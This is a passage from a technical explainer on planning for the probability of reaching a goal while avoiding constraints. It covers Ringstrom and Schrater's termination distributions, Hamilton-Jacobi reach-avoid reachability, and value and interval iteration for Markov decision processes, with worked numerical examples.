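Here x is the part of the state the agent controls directly, such as its position, and z contains the other parts. Π_k is the product over those other parts, and ρ_k is the probability that part k moves from its initial value to its final value in t steps.

The theorem requires that the option's goal not depend on any part of the state other than the agent's position, though it may also depend on the action. The goal and constraint functions must split into separate functions for the different parts of the state. Until the policy ends, it must have the same effect on the other parts wherever the agent goes. This simple version also requires that nothing in the other parts, such as an empty battery, can end the run by time t.

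Ringstrom and Schrater keep the effect uniform by turning exceptions into constraints. For example, they would forbid a policy for fetching honey from drinking at a lake on the way, and would treat drinking as a separate option. They can also divide the world into regions with different effects. In one example, an agent would overheat if it crossed a hot region directly to its goal, so it first cools down in a cold region and then re-enters the hot region closer to the goal. The planner needs the duration of each option to check that the agent neither overheats nor freezes.

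They also give a general formula for cases in which another part of the state can end the run. It multiplies the probability that the first terminating event happens at time t by a separate prediction for each part of the state. Their proof replaces the average of a product with a product of averages. This is valid for deterministic dynamics, but if the dynamics are random, the formula is wrong in general. On the short route, for example, the run ends at step 1 with probability 0.8, and the robot is at g at step 1 with probability 0.6. Multiplying these gives 0.48, but the run ends at g at step 1 with probability 0.6. The two events aren't independent, because a robot that has reached g has always finished its run.

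We can correct the formula and still handle each part separately, as long as the parts evolve independently until the run ends. For each part, we calculate the probability that it is in its chosen final state at time t and has had no earlier terminating event, then multiply these probabilities. From this we subtract the same product with the added requirement that no terminating event happens at time t either. The difference is the probability that the run ends in those states at time t. On the short route at step 1, this gives 0.6 − 0 = 0.6 at g, and 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 at s0, where the run continues. The simpler formula remains correct under its own conditions, even if the agent's movement is random.

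### Ruling out plans in a simpler problem

Some plans are impossible whatever the map looks like. If an animal must collect a key before any honey, and it already has honey but no key, it has broken the rule wherever it is standing. A planner can discover this by solving a smaller problem that tracks only which tasks are complete and lets the animal complete any of them at will.

Ringstrom and Schrater prove that the feasibility of the full problem is never higher than that of the smaller one:

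κ*(σ, z, x) ≤ κ*_sub(σ),

where σ is the part of the state that the smaller problem keeps. The glossary in their appendix prints this inequality the wrong way round, but the theorem and its proof have it right. They call the result *sublimation*.

The bound holds because the smaller problem differs from the real one in three ways, none of which can make success less likely. Its agent can choose its effects on σ freely, whereas the real agent has to get to the right place first. It uses the highest probability of success that the goal function gives for any combination of the other parts of the state. It also drops all the constraints on those parts, which requires the constraint function to be a product of separate functions.

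For example, suppose g is a door with a keypad lock that opens with probability 0.9 and otherwise jams permanently. The smaller problem contains only the lock, so its feasibility is 0.9. The overall probability can't exceed this, whichever route the robot takes to the door. If the robot takes the long route, it reaches and opens the door with probability 8/9 × 0.9 = 0.8.

A value of zero in the smaller problem proves that the full problem is infeasible, but a positive value doesn't prove that it is feasible. The relaxed planning problems that Hoffmann studied have the same limitation. The bound also rules nothing out if σ is unrelated to the goal and the constraints. For example, if the goal is just to reach a certain position, a smaller problem that contains only the task record gives a value of one.

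In one of Ringstrom and Schrater's examples, the bound lets a planner abandon some branches before it reaches a dead end. This saves only two search steps, but the problem has just three goals. A planner can also keep the solution to the smaller problem if the goals move to other places on the map, since the rules about their order haven't changed.

### The honey badger's plan

Ringstrom and Schrater combine these techniques in a larger example. A honey badger has to bring honey and flowers to a friend on the other side of a mountain range. The only pass has a locked door, and a sleeping bear guards the key. The badger has to fetch the key before the honey and flowers, because their smell would wake the bear. It must also avoid fire, and it must drink at a lake before it dies of thirst. It moves in the intended direction with probability 0.95.

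The planner searches through sequences of options and uses the termination distributions to predict the badger's position, its thirst and the items it has collected. The smaller problem is enough to show that one plan breaks the rule about the key, so the planner discards it. In another plan, the badger is certain to die of thirst. The plan the planner selects succeeds with probability 0.3 and violates a constraint with probability 0.7.

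The plan's success probability is only 0.3, even though the animal usually goes where it intends, because the risks accumulate over the plan. For example, if each of five stages succeeded with probability 0.8, the whole plan would succeed with probability 0.33. The termination distribution shows where the plan fails, including the probability that the animal ends in the fire during a particular stage.

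The value of 0.3 also belongs to a fixed sequence of options, so a higher value may be achievable. In the building example, suppose a second way to search for the office succeeds with probability 0.8 from the east door and 0.2 from the west. A robot that must choose its search method in advance has at most a 0.57 probability of doing both tasks. If it can choose after seeing which door it used, the probability rises to 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.75. Ringstrom and Schrater leave finding such adaptive plans to future work. They also acknowledge that searching for a plan can take exponentially long, even though their method makes the predictions manageable.

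### Comparison with other predictive representations

Reinforcement learning researchers already had several ways to summarise where a policy leads. The best known is the *successor representation*, which gives the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits counting for less. If P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy and γ is a discount factor, the successor representation is I + γP + γ²P² + …. Multiplying each state's reward by its expected discounted visits and adding the results gives the expected total discounted reward.

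On the short route, with γ = 0.9, the successor representation gives g a value of about 6.6 if the robot stays there after it arrives. This number combines the probability of arrival, the time of arrival and the length of the stay, so we can't tell from it alone that the robot succeeds with probability 0.75.

Ringstrom and Schrater argue that successor representations don't record success and failure, can't be combined into sequences in the same way, and don't split up when the state has many parts. These criticisms are fair for the usual version, but the matrix (I − N)⁻¹ in their proof is itself a successor representation, with γ = 1, for a process that stops when the run ends. Their method's advantage comes from choosing the right stopping events and keeping the times separate, rather than from avoiding visit counts.

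The *first-occupancy representation* counts only the first visit to each state and discounts it by the time of arrival. For the short route it gives g a value of 0.54/0.82, or about 0.66. This value doesn't depend on how long the agent stays at g, but it still combines probability with time. If γ is 0.9, a certain arrival after two steps has the value 0.9² = 0.81, and so does an arrival after one step with probability 0.9. The termination distribution distinguishes these two cases. Multiplying each η(x_f, t | x) by γ^t and the reward at x_f, and summing the results, gives the discounted value.

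Standard models of options already predict where an option ends, and planners can already combine these models into sequences. The models usually multiply the probability of each ending by γ^t and sum over t, so the discounts combine correctly when one option follows another. The termination distribution also keeps the ending times, which a planner needs if the agent's battery is running down or a shop is about to close.

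Ringstrom and colleagues' 2020 *jump operator* is a closer predecessor. It also uses an absorbing Markov chain and its matrix of expected visits, but the chain can end only by completing the goal. The operator leaves out how long a policy takes and where it fails. Adding failure copies and keeping each power of the transition matrix separate turns the operator into the termination distribution.

Ringstrom and Schrater also describe how to calculate a termination distribution for a policy found by maximising reward, by simulating the probabilities forward from each starting state until they reach a final state. They object that this takes a second calculation, whereas their method produces the policy and the distribution together. Their method may save computation for a planner that will reuse the policy from many starting states. But with 1,000 states and 100 time steps, a full table of η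 has up to 100 million entries, compared with 1,000 for κ. If the agent always starts from the same state, a single forward calculation gives the same answer with at most 100,000 entries.

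## What does it become when nothing is random?

If every action has only one possible result, a policy produces a single run from each starting state, so the termination distribution puts all its probability on one ending, at one place and time. If the goal and the constraints are also yes-or-no conditions, κ_π(x) is one when the run from x succeeds and zero when it fails. The problem is then to find the *feasible set*, or capture basin, which is the set of states where κ* is one.

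The recursion becomes simpler as well. When f_g and f_c depend only on the state and take only the values zero and one,

κ*(x) = min{f_c(x), max{f_g(x), max_u κ*(x′)}},

where u is an action and x′ is the state it leads to. The agent must be safe now, and it must either be at the goal or have an action that leads to a feasible state. Multiplication has become a minimum and addition has become a maximum.

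### The drift example

The rest of this section uses a small deterministic example. A robot hops down a slope with cells numbered 1 to 7. Each hop takes it one or two cells downhill, so x′ = x + u with u = 1 or 2. The target is cell 6. Cell 4 is an obstacle, but the robot can hop over it. Cell 7 is the bottom of the slope, and the robot stays there if it reaches it.

From cell 1, the robot can end in any of the three ways:

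- Short hops take it through cells 2 and 3 into the obstacle.
- Long hops take it through cells 3 and 5 to cell 7, past the target, which is a dead end.
- Two long hops and a short one take it through cells 3 and 5 to the target.

Each of these runs ends on the third hop. The first two policies have κ_π(1) = 0 and the last has κ_π(1) = 1, so κ*(1) = 1.

To find the feasible set, we work backwards from the target. We start with cell 6 and repeatedly add every safe cell from which some hop leads into the set. The first round adds cell 5. Cell 4 also has a hop to the target, but it is unsafe. The second round adds cell 3, from which a long hop leads to cell 5, and the third adds cells 1 and 2. A fourth round adds nothing, so the feasible set is {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}. Of the two remaining cells, 4 is the obstacle and 7 is a dead end. We didn't need to know beforehand that cell 7 was a dead end, because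 we can tell from the fact that it is safe and no round added it.

### Shortest paths

The number of the round in which a cell joins the set equals the smallest number of hops from that cell to the target, so finding shortest paths also finds the feasible set. Ringstrom and Schrater state this equivalence in terms of costs. Let every step cost c, and let v(x) be the lowest total cost of getting from x to the goal without a violation. If v(x) is finite, then κ*(x) = 1 and the policy succeeds after v(x)/c steps. If no such path exists, v(x) is infinite, κ*(x) = 0, and the policy ends immediately in the state where it started. In the drift example, cells 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6 have path lengths of 3, 3, 2, 1 and 0 respectively, and cells 4 and 7 have infinite path lengths.

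If there is only one goal state, a single number for each state thus gives the whole termination distribution. This fails once outcomes are random. In the two-route example, the robot might never reach the goal whichever route it takes, so the expected path length is infinite for both, even though the long route succeeds more often.

In a deterministic problem, the agent can also predict every state it will pass through, so a fixed list of actions does as well as a policy that reacts to what happens. Ringstrom and Schrater use this to prove that searching through fixed sequences of options finds an optimal plan for such a problem, as long as the agent has an option for ending in each state with each action.

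### From yes or no to margins

A cell-by-cell search does not apply directly to an aircraft, because its position and speed vary continuously. For such systems, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability replaces the yes-or-no functions with *margin functions*, which measure how far a state is from the target or from the unsafe set.

The target margin ℓ(x) is at most zero inside the target and positive outside it. The safety margin g(x) is positive inside the unsafe set and at most zero outside it. Lower numbers are better for both. In the drift example, we can use

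ℓ(x) = |x − 6| − 0.5 and g(x) = 0.5 − |x − 4|.

Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, combine the two margins into a score for a run. At each time τ, we take the worse of the target margin at that moment and the worst safety margin so far. The score of the run is the best of these numbers over all times, and the *reach-avoid value* V is the best score that any choice of controls can achieve:

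V(x) = min over controls and τ of max{ℓ(x_τ), max_{s ≤ τ} g(x_s)}.

The score is zero or less only if the agent reaches the target before violating a constraint. If it violates one first, the worst safety margin so far stays positive, and reaching the target later can't bring the score down to zero or below. So V(x) ≤ 0 exactly when x is in the feasible set.

This equivalence can fail when there is no deadline. If an agent halves its distance to the target on every step, its target margin approaches zero, so the limiting score is zero, but the agent never arrives. *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (Li, Gong and Herbert, 2026) excludes such cases by leaving the boundary out of the target and requiring a value strictly below zero. The problem does not arise in the drift example, which has only seven cells.

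The value satisfies a recursion much like the one for κ*:

V(x) = max{g(x), min{ℓ(x), min_u V(x′)}}.

The innermost term, min_u V(x′), is the best value the agent can get by continuing. The minimum with ℓ(x) lets the agent count its present position instead, if that is better. The maximum with g(x) prevents the value from being better than the present safety margin, whatever happens later.

The recursion for κ* is a special case of the recursion for V. If we set each margin to −1 where the agent meets the condition and +1 where it doesn't, we get V = 1 − 2κ*, which is −1 on the feasible set and +1 elsewhere. Ordinary margins add information about distance without changing which states are feasible.

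### The values in the drift example

We can solve the recursion by starting with max{ℓ, g}, the value if the run has to end immediately. Each round of updates then allows the run one more step.

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target margin ℓ | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Safety margin g | −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.5 |
| V with no hops | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
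| V with one hop | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| V with two hops | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| V with three hops | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

For any number of hops k, a cell has a negative value after k rounds if and only if the robot can reach the target from it in at most k hops. The cells therefore turn negative in the same order in which they joined the feasible set.

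Cells 4 and 7 both have the value +0.5, although the robot has hit the obstacle in cell 4 and has only missed the target in cell 7. The two failing policies from cell 1 also both score +0.5, although the run of short hops hits the obstacle and the run of long hops overshoots. V therefore doesn't distinguish a violation from a missed target. We can separate the two cells by repeating the calculation without the obstacle. The value of cell 4 then falls to −0.5, so the obstacle was the only reason for failure there, while the value of cell 7 stays at +0.5. Multiplying ℓ by ten would also separate them, by raising the value of cell 7 to 5, but that difference would reflect only our choice of units.

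The starting values matter, as they did for κ. At cell 7, where the robot can only stay, the recursion is V(7) = max{−2.5, min{0.5, V(7)}}, and every number from −2.5 to 0.5 satisfies it. If we started V(7) at −1, it would stay at −1, and the target would seem reachable from the bottom of the slope. We therefore have to start V from max{ℓ, g} and work down, just as we had to start κ from zero and work up. In both cases, we begin by assuming that the agent has no time left to improve its position. Li and colleagues describe the same sensitivity to starting values in continuous time, and discounted versions of the recursion remove it.

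### What happens after success

Like κ, V does not depend on what happens after the agent reaches the target. Suppose the bottom of the slope is also an obstacle and the robot can't stop hopping. Every run then ends in a violation, so no state is safe forever. The feasible set is still {1, 2, 3, 5, 6}, because the robot can reach cell 6 before cell 7.

Hsu and colleagues point out that an agent in a feasible state need not be able to stay safe indefinitely, and they give a case where this is useful. A designer may want to keep a self-driving car out of an intersection only until it reaches a place where other traffic can see it. After that, the constraint no longer applies and the car can enter.

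If the constraints must hold until the deadline, the score should instead be the worse of the best target margin and the worst safety margin over the whole period. With this score, no cell in the modified example would be feasible once the deadline allowed enough hops. A designer who uses V for a task such as landing a drone should therefore check that the drone can stay safe after it lands, or include that condition in the target.

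### Continuous time

When time is continuous, there is no next state x′, and the recursion becomes a differential equation. Suppose a ferry is 4 km from a harbour with 3 hours left, its top speed is 1 km/h, and there are no obstacles. If ℓ is the distance to the harbour, the closest the ferry can get is 1 km, so V = 1. Each hour it sits still raises V by 1, because less time is left. Heading for the harbour at full speed lowers V by 1 per hour, which cancels the effect of the lost time, so V stays constant along the best route.

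In symbols, ∂V/∂t + H = 0. The first term is the rate at which V changes with time if the agent stays where it is. The second is the *Hamiltonian*,

H = min_u ∇V · f(x, u),

where f(x, u) is the agent's velocity under control u and ∇V is the slope of V. It gives the fastest rate at which the agent can lower V by moving.

The full equation also has to include the two margins. Fisac, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Reach-Avoid Problems with Time-Varying Dynamics, Targets and Constraints*, write it as

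max{min{∂V/∂t + H, ℓ − V}, g − V} = 0,

with V = max{ℓ, g} at the deadline. This is a *variational inequality*, an equation in which different terms can be the active one in different places. There are three cases:

- Where ∂V/∂t + H = 0, the agent does best to keep moving, and the value comes from later in the run.
- Where V = ℓ, the agent will never do better than its present position.
- Where V = g, the present safety margin is what limits the value.

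These are the three terms of the discrete recursion. V usually has kinks where one case changes to another, and its slope is undefined there. Fisac and colleagues therefore use *viscosity solutions*, for which one tests the equation at a kink using smooth functions that touch V from above or below. They prove that V is the only such solution if the velocities and margins change smoothly enough.

The margins make this practical. κ* jumps from one to zero at the edge of the feasible set, so its slope is zero or undefined and gives the agent no direction to follow. V changes gradually, and the best control is the one that attains the minimum in H. Fisac and colleagues note that imposing the constraints directly, instead of through g, generally produces a value function with jumps, which causes numerical problems.

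### A disturbance that works against the agent

A deterministic model is unrealistic for an aircraft in wind. One remedy is to give the wind a probability distribution. Hamilton-Jacobi methods usually assume only that the wind stays within known limits, and ask whether the agent can succeed against the worst wind within them. The problem is then a game in which the agent tries to lower V and the disturbance tries to raise it, and the discrete recursion becomes

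V(x) = max{g(x), min{ℓ(x), min_u max_w V(x′)}},

where w is the disturbance.

Suppose a headwind can shorten any of the hopping robot's hops by one cell. In cell 5, the robot needs a short hop if the air is still and a long one if the wind blows. If it must choose before it can sense the wind, every attempt can fail, because a short hop leaves it in place if the wind blows and a long one overshoots if the air is still. Only cell 6 is then feasible. If the robot can sense the wind before it hops, cell 5 is feasible too. Cell 3 remains infeasible because, against a constant headwind, the robot can only stay there or land on the obstacle. Cells 1 and 2 are infeasible for the same reason.

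The order of play is therefore part of the problem's definition. In continuous time, researchers describe it with *non-anticipative strategies*, which let one player respond to what the other is doing now but not to what it will do later. Margellos and Lygeros (2009), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games*, give this advantage to the agent, while Li and colleagues give it to the disturbance. Fisac and colleagues treat both versions and show that the feasible set is never larger when the disturbance has the advantage. The two versions often agree, for example when the velocity is the sum of a part the agent chooses and a part the wind chooses. Each player's best choice is then the same whatever the other does, so H does not depend on who has the advantage. The hopping robot's moves also add up in this way, but each hop is a large step, so knowing the wind in advance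 still helps.

A worst-case answer can be very cautious. If the headwind affected each hop at random with probability 0.5, a robot that committed first would be certain to reach the target from cell 5, since it could keep making short hops until one succeeded. From cells 1, 2 and 3, it could succeed with probability 0.5. In the game, all four cells are infeasible. This is right if the disturbance is an opponent or if any failure is unacceptable, but it doesn't help in choosing between cell 5 and cell 3.

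Margellos and Lygeros applied the game to two aircraft whose routes cross. Each aircraft must enter a target window, a region it has to reach during a given period, while staying out of a protected zone around the other aircraft, 5 nautical miles in radius and 2,000 feet high. The wind can blow at up to 12 m/s in each direction, and the pilots can vary their airspeed by up to 10% from normal. The calculation first finds the states at the start of the period from which an aircraft can enter its window in time. It then finds the earlier states from which the aircraft can reach one of those states without a conflict. The result excludes the protected zone and also some states outside it from which the aircraft would end up in the zone. An aircraft in one of these states has not yet come too close to the other, but it can no longer complete its task safely.

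### Moving targets and obstacles

If the target or the obstacles move, V depends on time as well as the state. Suppose the target in the drift example is open only at the moment of the second hop. A robot that starts in cell 3 arrives on time. One that starts in cell 5 is closer, but it has to keep hopping, so it arrives too early.

Margellos and Lygeros add a control that can slow the whole system to a standstill, which lets the agent arrive at any time before the deadline. An agent that reaches the target early can freeze there, so it only has to be in the target at the deadline. In their equation, this replaces H with min{0, H}, because the agent can freeze whenever moving would make things worse. The extra control is less helpful when the target moves, because the target would move away from the frozen agent.

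Fisac and colleagues let ℓ and g change with time in the variational inequality. Adding time to the state would also work, but it would add a dimension to the calculation. Their program works backwards from the deadline on a grid of states. At each time step it updates V with the Hamiltonian, takes the minimum with the current ℓ, and then takes the maximum with the current g.

In Fisac and colleagues' first test, a vehicle with speed 0.5 tries to reach a square target that moves down at speed 1.5, while a smaller square obstacle moves down at speed 1. A vehicle just below the obstacle has not collided yet, but it can't get out of the way in time. The positions where this happens form a triangle, which at these speeds extends about 0.17 below an obstacle that is 0.2 wide. They also worked out the feasible set by geometry. Compared with that solution, their program's average error was about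 a tenth of the grid spacing, and its largest error was about half the spacing.

The second test is a game between an attacker that moves in a plane and a defender that moves along a line. The new method needs a grid with three dimensions instead of four. It found the same feasible set as the older approach, to within one grid cell, with much less computation.

### One task that covers the others

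Researchers had developed separate Hamilton-Jacobi equations for five basic tasks, all with a deadline. *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues, 2026) shows that all five are special cases of a *generalized reach-avoid task*. In this task, the agent succeeds by reaching the target before the deadline or by being in a separate final set at the deadline. It must satisfy the constraints until it succeeds.

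| Basic task | Target | Constraints | Final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be in a set at the deadline | none | none | that set |
| Reach a target by the deadline | yes | none | adds nothing |
| Stay safe until the deadline | none | yes | every safe state |
| Stay safe and be in a set at the deadline | none | yes | that set |
| Reach a target safely by the deadline | yes | yes | adds nothing |

The differential equation is the same as for the ordinary reach-avoid problem. Only the condition at the deadline changes, from max{ℓ, g} to max{g, min{ℓ, m}}, where m is the margin to the final set.

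If there is no disturbance, we can solve for the two ways of succeeding separately and keep the better value in each state, because the agent can choose one way at the start and stick to it. This can fail in a game against a disturbance. In a counterexample by Hirsch and colleagues, a point starts at −2 on a line and has 4 seconds. The agent can push it right at a speed of up to 1, and the disturbance can push it either way at up to 1. The target is the interval between −1 and 1, and the final set is everything to the left of 1. The disturbance can keep the point out of the target by always pushing left, or make it end outside the final set by always pushing right. So the agent can't guarantee either kind of success separately, but it always achieves one of them. If the point ends to the right of the target, it must have passed through the target, and otherwise it ends in the final set.

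The generalized task can also describe an opponent's goal. To defeat an agent with an ordinary reach-avoid task, the opponent must either force a violation before the agent reaches the target or keep the agent out of the target until time runs out. This goal is a generalized task rather than an ordinary one, because the opponent can succeed by running out the clock. Hirsch and colleagues prove that the opposite of any generalized task is also a generalized task.

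Tasks can also follow one another. Suppose a taxi has to reach its depot by noon or, failing that, be somewhere at noon from which it can still complete an afternoon job. We can solve the afternoon problem first and use its value at noon in place of m in the morning problem. Margellos and Lygeros joined the two stages of their aircraft calculation in a similar way. This method passes one number for each state back from the later task, whereas the termination distribution passes probabilities forward from one option to the next.

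### Why grids fail in high dimensions

These equations rarely have a closed-form solution, so the usual solvers store V at the points of a grid. With 100 points along each dimension, two state variables need 10,000 values and three need a million. Five need 10 billion, or about 40 gigabytes at four bytes each, and six need about 4 terabytes. A drone model with twelve variables, for its position, orientation and their rates of change, would need 10²⁴ values. The solver also has to update every value at every time step.

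Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five continuous state variables. Better computers raise this limit slowly, since a thousand times as much memory allows only one and a half more dimensions at this resolution. A coarser grid allows somewhat more dimensions, but it can miss narrow obstacles or narrow gaps between obstacles.

Engineers therefore often simplify the model before they solve it. A full model of an aircraft has five or six state variables. Margellos and Lygeros assumed that each aircraft keeps a constant heading on each segment of its route, which left only two variables, altitude and distance along the segment. They also ran a separate two-dimensional calculation for each aircraft instead of a four-dimensional one for the pair, and compared the results at each step to find possible conflicts. These simplifications made the problem solvable, but the guarantee covers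 only aircraft that follow the simplified model. Other researchers keep the full model and train a neural network to approximate V, which avoids the grid but introduces errors that they have to control.

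## How is the highest achievable probability computed when outcomes are random?

The recursion for a fixed policy needs only one change to give κ*, the highest probability that any policy can achieve. Instead of using the policy's action in each state, we use the best one:

κ*(x) = max_a { f1(x, a) + f2(x, a) E[κ*(x′)] }.

With a deadline, we can compute the highest achievable probability exactly by working backwards from the last step. Without a deadline, the equation for this probability can have many solutions, and most of the difficulty is in finding the right one and knowing when a computed approximation is close enough to it.

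### With a deadline

Control theorists have used the version with a deadline for some time. *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* traces it to work by Abate and colleagues in 2008 and by Summers and Lygeros in 2010. Let V_k(x) be the highest probability of success from x with k steps left. In the notation of Kariotoglou and colleagues, except that they number the steps from the start,

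V_0(x) = 1_K(x)

V_k(x) = max_u { 1_K(x) + 1_{K′∖K}(x) E[V_{k−1}(x′)] }.

K is the target and K′ is the safe set, which contains the target. The function 1_K is one inside K and zero outside it, and 1_{K′∖K} is one at states that are safe but not in the target.

To get this from the recursion for κ*, we set f_g = 1_K and f_c = 1_K′. The terms then match as follows:

| Control theory | Ringstrom and Schrater | Meaning |
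|---|---|---|
| 1_K | f1 = f_g f_c | the agent succeeds now |
| 1_{K′∖K} | f2 = (1 − f_g) f_c | the agent carries on |
| 1 − 1_K′ | 1 − f_c | the agent violates a constraint |
| V_{k−1}(x′) | κ*(x′) | the prospects from the next state |

The only other difference is that the control theorists' version counts the steps left.

In the two-route example, each route's column shows the robot's probability of success if it takes that route now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

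| Moves left | Short route at s0 | Long route at s0 | Best at s0 | Corridor s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.888 |
| 4 | 0.774 | 0.886 | 0.886 | 0.889 |

For example, with two moves left, the long route takes the robot to the corridor with probability 0.9 and leaves it at s0 with probability 0.1. With one move left, the robot can succeed with probability 0.8 from the corridor and 0.6 from s0, so its probability of success by the long route is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.78.

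The best action at s0 depends on the time left. The robot should take the short route with one move left and the long route with two or more. With two moves, the best policy is therefore to try the long route and, if the robot slips, switch to the short route for the last move. Sticking to either route succeeds with probability 0.72. Switching after a slip adds 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, which raises the probability to 0.78.

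So a policy for a problem with a deadline is a table that gives an action for each combination of state and steps left. As the number of steps grows, the best value at s0 approaches 8/9 and the switch matters less. A robot with three moves gains only 0.006 from the switch, because it has to slip twice before it uses the short route.

If there are infinitely many actions, there may be no best one. Suppose a robot can choose any speed below 1, and it succeeds with a probability equal to its speed. Its probability of success can be arbitrarily close to 1, but there is always a better speed. Kariotoglou and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the set of actions is closed and bounded, and that the probabilities of the next state change continuously with the action.

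### Without a deadline

*Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros, 2009) studies the same problem with no time limit. It proves that κ* satisfies the recursion and that some policy whose choices don't depend on the time achieves κ*. The theorem assumes that every run eventually reaches the target or the unsafe set, whatever the policy.

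The two-route example meets this assumption if we count the pit as unsafe. The value of the corridor is then 8/9, and the value v of the start satisfies

v = max{0.6 + 0.2v, 0.8 + 0.1v}.

The only solution is v = 8/9.

If the robot can also wait at s0, as in the earlier examples, the equation becomes

v = max{0.6 + 0.2v, 0.8 + 0.1v, v}.

Every number from 8/9 to 1 solves the equation. If v is 0.95, for example, the short route gives 0.79, the long route gives 0.895 and waiting gives 0.95. The largest of these is 0.95, so the two sides agree. But the robot can't succeed with probability 0.95. Waiting gives 0.95 only because we assumed the robot would still have that probability of success afterwards.

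The true probability κ* is the least solution. Let W be any solution with values between zero and one, and let V_0 be one on the target and zero elsewhere. W is at least as large as V_0 everywhere. Updating both functions preserves this order and leaves W unchanged, so W is also at least as large as V_1, V_2, and so on, and therefore at least as large as the limit of the V_k. In a model with finitely many states and actions, that limit is κ*, since no policy can do better than V_k in k steps. *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) uses this characterisation to compute κ*.

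We can find the least solution the same way as for a fixed policy, by starting from zero everywhere except the target and repeating the update. This method is called *value iteration*. The waiting robot's values are again 0.6, 0.78 and 0.87.

### When the values are right but the policy is wrong

Even correct values don't always give a correct policy, as we saw with the robot that always waits when waiting and taking the long route have equal values.

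Chatterjee and colleagues explain the failure with two conditions. A policy is *thrifty* if none of its actions lowers, on average, the best achievable probability of success. It is *equalizing* if the value the agent could still collect shrinks to zero on average. They prove that a policy is optimal exactly when it is both.

The robot that always waits is thrifty but not equalizing, because its best achievable probability stays at 8/9 however long it waits. A robot that always takes the short route is equalizing, since its run soon ends, but it is not thrifty. Each time it chooses the short route, its best achievable probability falls from 8/9 to an average of 7/9. It makes this choice 1.25 times on average, so it loses 1.25/9, or about 0.14, which is the difference between 8/9 and the short route's success probability of 0.75.

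With a deadline, waiting uses up a move, so the tie disappears. A robot with three moves left reaches the goal with probability 0.87 if it takes the long route and 0.78 if it waits first. Without a deadline, a planner can choose among the tied actions by working back from the goal. It marks the goal, then repeatedly finds an unmarked state where one of the best actions might lead to a marked state, chooses that action, and marks the state. The resulting policy always has some chance of making progress, so in a finite model it cannot wait forever.

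### Finding zeros and ones without arithmetic

A program can find the dead ends, where the value is zero, before it does any numerical work. It starts with the set of goal states and repeatedly adds every safe state in which some action has a positive probability of leading into the set. In the two-route example, this adds s0 and s1. The cliff and the pit are never added, so their values are zero. The same search finds the feasible set in a deterministic problem, but here a state is added even if success from it is only possible, not certain.

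This determines which states are dead ends in any model small enough to list state by state. Planners often can't list every state, because a problem described by just 50 yes-or-no facts can have 2⁵⁰ (about a thousand trillion) of them, so they rely on estimates instead.

A second search finds the states from which some policy is certain to succeed. The program starts with all the states where success is possible and removes every action that might lead out of this set. It then removes the states that can no longer reach the goal, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. In the two-route example, the program removes the corridor first, because the robot might fall into the pit from there. It then removes the start, because both routes now risk leaving the set, and only the goal is left.

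Neither search uses the sizes of the probabilities. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each attempt at the target succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the player to a place where it can start again. The highest probability of success is one, and it would still be one if each attempt succeeded with probability 0.01.

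### Removing traps

The first search solves the problem caused by the pit, but not the one caused by letting the robot wait. Waiting creates a *trap*, a set of states in which the agent can stay forever. Verification researchers call a trap an *end component* if the agent can also get from any state in it to any other. The start s0 is an end component on its own when the robot can wait there.

Deleting actions that do nothing isn't enough, because a trap can contain several states. Suppose a robot can walk freely between two rooms, A and B. Each room has an exit that the robot can try once, and it succeeds with probability 0.5 in A and 0.7 in B. The equations are

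κ*(A) = max{0.5, κ*(B)} and κ*(B) = max{0.7, κ*(A)}.

Giving both rooms the same number, from 0.7 to 1, solves the equations, even though neither room has an action that leaves the robot where it is.

The remedy is to merge each end component into a single state and keep only the actions that can leave it. The merged room has two actions, which lead to the goal with probabilities 0.5 and 0.7, so its value is 0.7. Merging doesn't change the answer, because a robot in A can always walk to B first. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes this transformation and notes that it preserves the maximal probability of reaching the goal. After merging, a run under any policy reaches the goal or a state of value zero with probability one, so the equation has only one solution.

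### Knowing when to stop

Value iteration from zero approaches κ* from below but usually never reaches it, so a program needs a stopping rule. Stopping when another round changes the values very little can give a result far below κ*.

Suppose that in each second a machine completes its task with probability one in a million, breaks down with probability one in a million, and otherwise keeps running. Success and failure are equally likely, so the correct value is 0.5. The first round raises the value from zero to 0.000001. A program that stops when the change is below 0.00001 would therefore return 0.000001. If it instead stopped when the change was below a millionth of the current value, it would return about 0.33.

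According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), until about a decade ago popular model checkers, the programs that verify Markov decision processes, produced only lower bounds on the highest achievable probability and had no reliable rule for stopping. Users could calculate in advance a number of rounds that would be enough, but that number stays the same even when the calculation converges quickly.

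Two groups then independently found a better rule, which is to compute an upper bound as well. This method is called *interval iteration*. It runs the same updates twice, once starting from zero and once starting from one, except at states whose values we already know. In the two-route example without waiting, the bounds at s0 are:

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
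| 2 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.892 | 0.022 |
| 4 | 0.8862 | 0.8893 | 0.0031 |
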